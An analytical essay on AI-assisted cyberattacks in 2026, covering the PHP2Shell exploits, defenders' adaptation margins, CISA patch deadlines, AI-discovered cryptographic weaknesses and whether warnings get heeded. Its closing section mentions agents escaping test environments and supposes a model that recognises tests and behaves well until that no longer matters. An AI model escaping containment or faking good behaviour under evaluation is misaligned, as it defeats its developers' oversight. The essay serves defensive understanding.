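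Attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, which gives defenders a large advantage. An organisation that can make only four repairs doesn't need to make ten thousand if it picks the right four. Predicting which flaws attackers will use is hard, and it will get harder if AI makes it easy to attack flaws that used to take too much effort.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

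That is roughly what happened with PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security company Calif worked out how to do so with some help from AI. The exploit could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the fix took months of work.

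InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before PHP published its fixes on 21 October. Late on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fixes, a suspicious request reached decoy servers that the security company OffSeq runs to observe attackers. The time to exploit was therefore −4 days if one counts attempts.

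According to InfoQ, website operators spent the day of the patch working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. An operator who needs a day to find out whether a flaw affects them has lost a third of a three-day window.

Attack attempts increased soon after the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) called this mass activity and noted that many servers were running outdated versions. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counted only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, on a small set of decoys that recorded attempts but could not be compromised. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found no reports establishing how many attacks had succeeded, and judged that the exploits posted online varied in effectiveness.

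Many of those exploits were useless. Google's analysts complained of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The useless ones wasted attackers' time, but defenders also had to check which exploits were real.

SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. Four days later, Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

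### Defence or luck

There is a good case that defence worked. Calif reported the flaws instead of selling them, so a fix was nearly ready when the details leaked. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reports that mass patching followed worldwide.

But patching can't explain all of it. Arghire had found many outdated servers, and if patching were the only protection, attackers should have compromised large numbers of them. Apparently they did not, which suggests that the flaws were difficult to exploit reliably. Experts had judged them impossible to exploit in 2024, and the public attack code mostly failed. Defenders were lucky that these flaws were so difficult to exploit, and the next one in software this common may be easier.

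There are two other possible explanations for the lack of reported mass exploitation. Hosting companies may have filtered out malicious requests before they reached old servers. A careful intruder could also have broken in without being detected and still have access.

By the time of the October scramble, the small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to the post-mortem that Ferreira describes. Leaving it alone was sensible for people with little time, as long as "nobody can exploit this" remained true. Every large software project has a list of bugs that somebody put aside for the same reason. AI can now go through such lists and retest each decision, and attackers can use it to do this as easily as Calif did.

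The October patch did not fully solve the problem either. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency patch. A month later, another flaw reopened a similar route into servers, as Arghire (2026) described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

### An adaptation margin for automated flaw-finding

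Friendly researchers warned PHP's maintainers. For society as a whole, the adaptation margin (the buffer minus the time defenders need) depends on when anyone could have known that AI would find serious unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 24 January 2024 | The NCSC expected AI to help already capable groups find flaws |
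| First test result | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview had found |
| First reported attack | 11 May 2026 | Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had made with AI |
| Wide availability | July 2026 to May 2027 | Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best ones |

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the May case, in which a criminal planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google stopped the attack before it started, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. This is close to an ideal precursor incident, since it was public, specific and harmless. It came 34 days after Anthropic's announcement, so anyone who had waited for a real attack before believing the laboratory result would have lost about a month.

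The last date, July 2026, is the least certain. It is based on the Singapore Consensus's shortest lag, three months, while Cheng and colleagues forecast a date between November 2026 and May 2027. The entrepreneur Steve Blank expects unskilled hackers to have tools like Mythos Preview within a few months and certainly within a year (Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*).

These are all judgements about when a model of similar quality will be available, and none of them measures how well a downloadable model writes exploits. The open models behind some of the autumn's attacks could find a forgotten password or an unpatched server, but that doesn't show they could do what Mythos Preview did to the Linux kernel. The buffer could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 13 months, and 7 is a reasonable middle value.

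The time defenders need varies much more. The values below are assumptions, tied to evidence where there is some:

- **A large software company** can fix a single flaw in weeks, but may have hundreds to work through. One to three months, with two as the middle value.
- **A volunteer project** may resemble PHP, which needed months once somebody had shown that the flaws were dangerous and had left them for two years before that. Three to 24 months, with six in the middle.
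- **A hospital or utility with supported software** has to wait for the software company and then install the patch. Verizon's median of 43 days adds about a month and a half to the company's two. Two to six months, with three and a half in the middle.
- **A hospital or utility with old systems** that no vendor supports has to replace them. One to three years, with two in the middle.

| Margin in months | Worst case: 3-month buffer, slow repair | Middle case: 7-month buffer | Best case: 13-month buffer, quick repair |
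|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | 0 | +5 | +12 |
| Volunteer project | −21 | +1 | +10 |
| Hospital or utility, supported software | −3 | +3.5 | +11 |
| Hospital or utility, old systems | −33 | −17 | +1 |

Whether defenders had time to adapt depends on the defender. A large software company adapts just in time even in the worst case. An operator with old systems is late in every case except the most favourable one, when it has one month to spare.

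Moving the buffer from 3 to 13 months shifts every margin by 10 months, which matters more to defenders whose repair time is less uncertain. The software company's repair time varies by only two months, so its margin depends almost entirely on the lag of open-weight models, and a developer that keeps a model private for another six months helps it significantly. For the volunteer project and the operator with old systems, uncertainty about repair time matters at least twice as much as the lag.

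The starting date matters most for the slowest defenders. An operator that had begun replacing old systems after the NCSC's forecast in January 2024 would have had 26 more months, moving the middle case from −17 to +9 months. That forecast was not a usable warning in the strict sense, because the NCSC didn't name a kind of system and expected the benefit to go to skilled groups. But an operator doesn't need a precise warning to justify replacing a computer that can no longer receive patches. Counting from mid-2025, when XBOW's AI tool was already outperforming people at finding flaws for money, adds ten months and still leaves the middle case at −7 months.

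All of these margins overstate the time defenders have in one respect, because they measure how long it takes for everyone to get the capability. The criminal Google stopped in May, for example, evidently had enough of it already.

Blank argues that defenders can never finish adapting, because attackers' capability doubles every four months. At that rate, a response that is adequate today will be eight times too slow in a year (2³) and 64 times too slow in two (2⁶). But fixed flaws stay fixed, and old code contains a limited number of them. The monthly number of exploited flaws rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2025 and 2026, while models' abilities grew much faster. Blank's practical advice is sounder than his arithmetic. He recommends that organisations measure how long they take to put a change into operation after identifying it, and treat each internal obstacle as a fault to repair.

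### What defenders did with the time

The clearest official response came on 10 June 2026, when CISA gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws in their networks, partly because hackers were using AI, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). Agencies used to have 14 to 21 days for most flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

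The new rule also has agencies choose what to fix by the risk in practice rather than a general severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system over the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it would give them full or only partial control. Depending on the answers, the agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next scheduled upgrade to fix the flaw. Since attackers use about one flaw in 431, this is a sensible way to allocate a fixed amount of repair work.

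Three days is about a fourteenth of Verizon's median, but CISA's order covers only federal agencies, not hospitals, water companies or local governments. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to introduce the system fully, so the rule was only partly in force when the PHP flaws appeared. Even with perfect compliance, agencies would have patched by 24 October, a week after the first recorded attempt.

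The order lets an agency that can't fix a system in time switch it off or take it off the internet, a provision other organisations could copy cheaply. A utility that needs two years to replace an old controller may be able to disconnect it this week. Staff then have to drive out to adjust the pump it controls instead of doing so from a desk, which costs money every month. But for attacks that arrive over the internet, disconnecting the controller turns a margin of −17 months into a positive one.

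Early access benefited the organisations that already had the most help. The best-known result from the period of Project Glasswing is the 271 flaws found in Mozilla's Firefox. Finding a flaw protects users only once a maintainer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Installation is easy for Firefox because browsers update themselves. Blank predicts that security work at the largest companies will not reach the county water utility or the regional hospital, whose systems will stay unpatched for years. This prediction is too strong for software that updates itself, but probably right for specialised equipment.

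Account bans delayed attackers less. A ban interrupts one attacker's use of one company's models, and the North Korean group that Anthropic banned in 2024 carried on without Claude. Bans may still have kept out unskilled people who had no alternative, but such cases would leave little trace in the record.

Automating defence would address the main bottleneck, which is writing and installing patches. An AI that writes a patch minutes after finding a flaw could considerably shorten the software company's part of the work. Installing the patch is harder to speed up, because someone has to make sure it won't stop a hospital ward's monitors or a pumping station. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, does not think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on yet.

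Formal verification would make many patches unnecessary. Programmers prove mathematically that software can't fail in a specified way, which rules out a whole class of flaws. This has traditionally taken so much expert labour that few projects have used it, but AI may reduce that labour. The National Academies' experts were asked to consider, among other things, how to combine AI with such methods. However, a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it doesn't protect against stolen passwords. Verification also depends on somebody still maintaining the software, so old controllers will be the last to benefit.

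### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Scholars call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. The idea comes from the study of war, where rivals have less reason to attack if a technology helps defenders more than attackers. A common rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many people believe the attacker has the advantage in cyber conflict, though experts have argued about it for decades.

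In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, nine that it favours the defender, and 48 further claims about what makes this kind of conflict distinctive. He then asked how AI at various levels of ability would change each one. He listed 44 expected effects but identified no overall winner. He expects AI to strengthen some of each side's advantages, weaken others, and leave some unchanged. Lohn describes the individual assessments as preliminary.

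The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to judge partly because it can be measured in several ways, including by what each side spends, how much damage each attack does, and how easily a weak country can threaten a strong one. These measures can move in different directions. In 2026 attacks became cheaper and more frequent, but each did about as much damage as before, so the balance moved towards attackers on spending and hardly at all on damage.

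The events of 2026 affect several of Lohn's arguments. One defensive advantage Lohn lists is that attacks take time, which gives defenders a chance to interrupt them, but the intruder who placed backdoors on three of an internet provider's servers in 13 minutes left little time to do so. Another is that defenders can observe their own networks, which still helps because AI agents are still noisy. Attackers have the advantage of choosing whom to strike, and a system like exploit_agent makes this advantage much larger by looking for targets that have not installed last week's patch.

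Lohn also lists the need for reliability as a burden on defenders, and the PHP case illustrates this. Hundreds of AI-written exploits failed with almost no loss to their authors, whereas hundreds of failed AI-written patches would have taken down websites all over the world. Until AI makes fewer mistakes, attackers can use it more freely than defenders can, which is a good reason to accept Chismon's forecast for the next year or two. This also suggests that more reliable models would reverse the balance, because errors do more harm to defenders.

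The NCSC's reassurance that good basic security prevents nearly everything it has seen seems to contradict this forecast, but Chismon is one of the authors of the blog post in which it appears. The reassurance is about what an organisation can achieve if it does the work. The forecast is about what will happen given how many don't. "A forgotten key or an unprotected API", the post warns, might once have gone unnoticed for years and now takes minutes to find. (An API is a connection through which programs exchange data.)

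Organisations used to be able to neglect security fairly safely because attackers had limited time to look for weaknesses. Before many AI agents were searching for them, the organisations in Verizon's study had left about three quarters of the flaws in CISA's catalogue unfixed or only partly fixed.

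## Whether a catastrophe could still come without usable warning

By December 2026, no AI-assisted cyberattack was known to have caused a catastrophe, meaning large numbers of deaths or millions of people left without power, water or money for weeks. The attacks on record are far smaller, but a catastrophe could still come without several more visible stages first if attacks vary enormously in size, attackers prepare in secret, or someone discovers a method that no earlier attacker had.

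### The largest loss so far is a poor guide to the next

Losses from cyberattacks have a heavy tail, which means that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the total. The next loss could be ten times the largest so far, which nobody would expect of adults' heights. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette examined how many people's personal data each breach exposed. Among large breaches, the share that exposed at least V people fell in proportion to 1 ÷ V^b, with b at about 0.7. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, breaches ten times as large were only about five times as rare. With b below 1, the average loss never settles at a stable value, because sooner or later a single breach outweighs all earlier breaches combined.

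Suppose this pattern holds over two periods, and the second has r times as many attacks as the first. The chance that the worst attack of the second period is more than k times as large as the worst of the first is then

chance = r ÷ (r + k^b)

| Worst attack of the second period | Heavy tail (b = 0.7) | Much lighter tail (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 times the old record, same number of attacks | 17% | 1% |
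| Over 10 times the old record, four times as many attacks | 44% | 4% |
| Over 100 times the old record, same number of attacks | 4% | 0.01% |
| Over 100 times the old record, four times as many attacks | 14% | 0.04% |

With the heavy tail, about one period in six brings an attack more than ten times worse than anything in the period before, even if the attackers haven't changed. The second row is relevant to 2026 because AI agents have so far increased the number of victims without making individual attacks more destructive, and a larger number of attacks makes an extremely destructive one more likely.

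These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 0.7 comes from old data on exposed records, which are a poor stand-in for deaths or days without electricity, and the number of people a breach can expose is limited by the world's population. *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, examined a decade of American breaches and found that a lognormal distribution fitted their sizes. A lognormal distribution also has a heavy tail, but the probability of extreme events falls faster with size than under Maillart and Sornette's formula. The paper also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade, although a few huge cases had made it seem that they had. A run of record losses or a quiet year can therefore be due to chance.

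A heavy tail makes the size of the next attack hard to predict, but it is less informative about the method. Cyber losses vary so much partly because thousands of organisations depend on the same software, so an attack on one supplier can reach all of them. An operator that sees a supplier attack ruin three small companies can limit what its own suppliers' software is allowed to do, but it can't learn from those companies whether to store generator fuel for three days or three weeks.

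### Access planted for later use

In February 2024, CISA, the FBI and the NSA warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It relied heavily on administration tools already on the machines, so defenders had little malware to find.

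A campaign like this doesn't fit on a scale of growing harm, because victims lose nothing while the intruders wait, and then many could lose service on the same day. The waiting also looks like espionage. Lohn took 48 propositions about cyber conflict from work by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. One is that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, which roughly means that someone who can get in to read a system's data is already most of the way to damaging it. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who were after sensitive data. A utility that found such an intruder would have trouble ruling out planned sabotage, though the advisory is not evidence of it.

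A large campaign is hard to keep secret, however. Suppose a state has access to 100 utilities, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of noticing. The chance that at least one notices within the first year is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Yet after five years, 0.95^5, or 77%, of the utilities would still not have noticed. A large campaign therefore almost certainly produces a warning, but most victims can't tell from it that they have been breached too.

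Other utilities can discover the same intruders if the utility that noticed them shares what to look for and the intruders behaved similarly everywhere. American agencies published such guidance in 2024. AI may make similar behavior less likely. The Russian group in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. If a group used different tools on each network, finding it on one would reveal less about how to find it on the others.

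### The cryptography findings of 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's signatures. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The widely used RSA system, for example, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but finding them from their product is hard. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on another problem of this type. Somebody who could solve these problems quickly could read private traffic and forge signatures, including the ones that tell a computer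 whether a software update is genuine. An attacker could then use software updates, the usual way to fix security flaws, to break into computers.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, so a patch cannot fix them and users have to move to different algorithms. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies and the government had been discussing this privately since the summer.

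In the preceding three years, AI-assisted attackers had stolen passwords, deceived employees and exploited unpatched software. None of them is known to have broken a widely used cipher, so a defender extrapolating from their attacks would not have expected such a break.

#### Signs from research

There were earlier signs in research, though. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for data whose sender and receiver share a key. Neither result affected systems in use. Anyone who read the post knew that AI could now do original cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, but not that the algorithms behind everyday web traffic would be next.

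Official timetables changed little at first. On 27 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, published its final plan for retiring the algorithms that a future quantum computer could break, including RSA and elliptic curves. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the plan allowed their use until 2035, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 and 2031. Five weeks later the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the transition immediately, and on 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable.

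Defenders were lucky that replacements existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The new findings do not affect the ones NIST has standardised. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after Anthropic's July post, thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis than during the transition to these algorithms, unless AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on at once. Preparing for quantum computers thus also helped defend against AI cryptanalysis, and that work began long before anyone had a usable warning about AI cryptanalysis.

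#### A margin for changing algorithms

The adaptation margin also equals the date the capability becomes widely available minus the date a defender finishes adapting. Suppose the companies made their discoveries around the start of August 2026, and freely available models trail by 3 to 12 months, the range in the Singapore Consensus. Others could then repeat the work starting sometime between November 2026 and August 2027.

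Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they finish at the end of June, their margin is between −8 months and +1 month. An organisation that finished at the end of 2030, in line with NIST's first milestone, would have a margin between −50 and −41 months. These figures may be too pessimistic, because an attack could require far more computing power than a criminal gang can rent. The lag of open-weight models would then be little help in estimating when gangs could carry it out.

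For some data the margin is already negative. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) highlights the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. This is another hidden preparation, and victims can't detect it at all. Under a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some secrets will come out if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to change the algorithm, and z is the number of years until attackers can break the old one. A clinic that must keep records confidential for 30 years and needs four years to change algorithms is exposed unless the old algorithm remains unbroken for another 34.

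#### A warning that left out the details

The government did not name the weakened algorithms. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the NSA's older guidance had already preferred other choices. Hurst added that people should move to the post-quantum algorithms either way. The warning was therefore usable even without details of the discovery.

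It also had drawbacks. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts tried to calm people while still advising companies to change algorithms quickly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried that a rushed change would cost far more than a planned one and could take down important systems.

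This discovery served as a warning because the people who made it told the government. A hostile state that found the same weaknesses would have kept quiet and read other countries' messages. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant AI findings in code-breaking. That might keep dangerous methods out of criminals' hands, but it would also let an agency that breaks codes influence when everyone else learns that a code is weak. Even in this case, several months passed between the private talks and the public announcement, months that an ordinary company could have used to prepare.

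### Why some scholars doubt that a cyber catastrophe is likely

Predictions of a catastrophic cyberattack go back to the 1990s, and James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that none had come true. One reason, Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), is that victims can usually repair the damage, so a state gains little from shutting down a rival's systems unless it also sends soldiers while those systems are down. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, and thinks Russia's preference for conventional weapons in Ukraine lends this some support. He adds that this view may underrate the value of the information hackers collect over the years.

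Motives also restrain many attackers. Criminals want to be paid, which requires a victim who still has money and a working bank. Spies want to stay unnoticed. A government that cut off another country's electricity could expect retaliation, and perhaps war.

NotPetya, by most accounts the most expensive cyberattack to date, supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. Russian military intelligence released the worm on 27 June 2017 through an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. It made computers unusable, spread around the world within hours and did over $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire network but was soon back to normal. Its chairman later said that staff had installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that the company had meanwhile handled about 80% of its usual volume by hand.

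Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. Andy Greenberg reports in Wired that the worm wiped every copy of the company's directory of network users except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the worm arrived. Maersk could also buy new computers and hire outside experts, because most of the world's companies were still working. The quick recoveries on record followed attacks that left these sources of help unharmed. Suppose the available specialists can rebuild 200 large networks a month. If 20 companies need them, all get help immediately. If 2,000 do, the last ones wait about ten months, and a hospital or a food distributor can't close for that long.

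Cyberattacks can destroy machinery, as the Stuxnet worm did to uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. Machinery is harder to replace than software, which can be reinstalled. A large power transformer, for example, is built to order and can take more than a year to arrive. Sabotage of this kind takes detailed knowledge of a particular plant, and that requirement has protected most plants so far.

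NotPetya also weakens the argument from motives. The attackers were apparently aiming at Ukraine, but the worm reached companies in many countries, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. Attackers can do far more damage than they intend, and in July's break-in at Hugging Face, no human had wanted an attack at all.

The sceptics' strongest reassurance has been that the people able to cause a catastrophe had little reason to, while those who might want one lacked the ability. Lohn writes that cyberterrorists seek disruption or destruction and are sometimes well funded, but historically have not been very skilled. AI weakens this reassurance more than it weakens the argument about repair, because it lowers the skill an attacker needs. Terrorists would still have to get past a model's safeguards or find a good enough open-weight model, and none is known to have managed such an attack. But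 the long record without a catastrophe comes from a period when expertise was scarce, so it is weaker evidence about a period when attackers can buy that expertise.

NotPetya also had a precursor incident. The WannaCry worm had disrupted British hospitals 46 days earlier by exploiting the same Windows flaw. Microsoft had published a patch in March, 105 days before NotPetya, but many organisations hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to machines that were up to date. Organisations had received a prominent and specific warning in time to do some of the necessary work, but NotPetya still caused record damage.

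### Whether people heed a warning

In 2026, a group of writers who want to halt the development of more general AI proposed a framework for predicting which "warning shots" would lead to action. They examined pandemics, several military uses of AI and attacks on critical infrastructure. The last column below shows how their criteria apply to the cyberattacks of 2026.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure |
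|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Agents have already broken into two Swiss operators |
| Timely | It comes while a response can still prevent the worst | Uncertain, and too late for many old systems |
| Visceral | People feel it | Only when a service stops |
| Sudden | There is one recognisable moment | Doubtful after a steady series of attacks |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Weak, since experts have predicted it for years |
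| Attributed to AI | People see AI as the cause | Sometimes, if investigators find records |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely, as AI is also a means of defence |

They also consider whether a policy is ready when the event happens, but leave this out of their comparison because it depends little on the type of event.

Two older attacks illustrate what makes an event visceral. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a technically impressive attack that drew little attention outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals used a less sophisticated attack to lock the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol across the Southeast, and the attack alarmed far more people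 than the one in Ukraine.

The writers' main worry about cyber is habituation. If each attack is only a little worse than the one before, people adjust, and no single event prompts them to act. This complicates the gradual-warning assumption, which needs harm to grow in small steps with time between them, because small steps are the easiest to get used to.

The cryptography findings are a small test of this theory. The July post about HAWK was a mild warning, and in October NIST's deadline was still 2035. December's announcement was sudden and official, and Reuters reported that it prompted Google and the software community Mozilla to speed up their own changes within days. This fits the theory, but December's warning was also far more relevant, because July's findings did not concern the algorithms that NIST planned to retire.

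Whether a warning succeeded depends on what one wanted from it. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies urged organisations to use "the defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), and presented AI as a way to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years. Advocates of resilience would count the letter as a success if organisations act on it. Under the framework, it would count as a failure, because it increases demand for AI by raising alarm about it.

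They disagree about what today's attacks are a warning of. Better defences are the right response if the danger is a worse cyberattack. But if today's attacks are an early sign of AI that nobody can control, patching servers protects a company from similar attacks, not from uncontrollable AI.

The essayist Gwern raised a more basic difficulty after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened some users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny, and Microsoft adjusted the software. Gwern argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is a judgment about what it means. Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, some people conclude that disaster was close and others that the danger was exaggerated. Somebody who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore still free to decide what counts as one. Accident investigations often find that a factory had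 many near misses before an explosion, and that managers had taken each one as proof that the plant could withstand such problems.

Cyber defenders can partly avoid this by deciding in advance what will count as a warning. Under CISA's June 2026 order, the answers to four questions set the deadline for each flaw, so action does not depend on anyone feeling alarmed. A water company's board could similarly decide now to take its old controllers off the internet as soon as an AI agent gets into the controls of any similar utility. Without such a rule, the board would first discuss the matter after the break-in, when every manager has a reason to argue that their company is different.

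Small incidents can also help without changing public opinion. Investigators study aircraft accidents, and engineers then change designs and procedures, whether or not passengers are still thinking about the crash. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in similarly established how the agents had communicated. Habituation matters less to this process than to politics, because engineers are paid to keep studying failures. But the process helps only where a known group of people can make the repair. Slowing down AI development or replacing a country's water controllers is a political decision that needs far more people to agree.

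### Pandemics and loss of control

An engineered pandemic would share the most worrying features of a cyber catastrophe, because somebody could prepare it in secret and a single release could spread worldwide, as NotPetya did. Defenders would have no small attacks to learn from, and they could not undo deaths the way they can restore data from a backup. A vaccine also takes far longer to make and distribute than a patch.

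Attribution would also be harder for a pathogen than for a cyberattack. Investigators sometimes recover a hacker's conversations with a model, whereas scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A pathogen designed with AI might show no sign that AI was used. An AI company could search its records only if it had kept them, and a careful attacker could split the work between several accounts and models.

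The response to COVID-19 also suggests that even enormous harm doesn't guarantee that governments will prepare for the next disaster. Estimates of excess deaths range from 15 to 35 million, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or improve air quality in public buildings.

The warning from tests does carry over to biology. Toner notes that leading AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Toner also judged that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Toner's examples of how to use the buffer include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many related viruses, and improving monitoring for outbreaks. Most of these would also help against natural diseases, so governments can justify them without knowing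 whether or when an AI-assisted attack will come. Similarly, the post-quantum algorithms were ready because people had prepared for something else.

Toner says explicitly that the buffer argument does not cover loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Humans have long experience with people misusing new tools, but no experience with machines more capable than they are.

The buffer is also shorter for a system that acts against its developer's wishes than it is for misuse. A criminal has to wait for access to a model, so with misuse the buffer lasts until the capability is widely available. A system acting on its own doesn't have to wait for release, so the buffer ends when the developer trains the first model with the necessary abilities, or first lets it use tools. A test of the finished model may then come too late, and the useful warnings are those from weaker models.

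Agents broke out of test environments in 2026, so developers already have such warnings to study. Toner also sees more scope for restrictions here, since they need to cover only the largest computing clusters. But a weaker model's failures are informative only if a stronger model would fail in the same visible way. A criminal who hides from investigators still leaves victims who notice that something is wrong. A model that can recognise a test, and has a reason to pass it, could instead behave well until its behaviour no longer mattered, and its developer would see fewer incidents.
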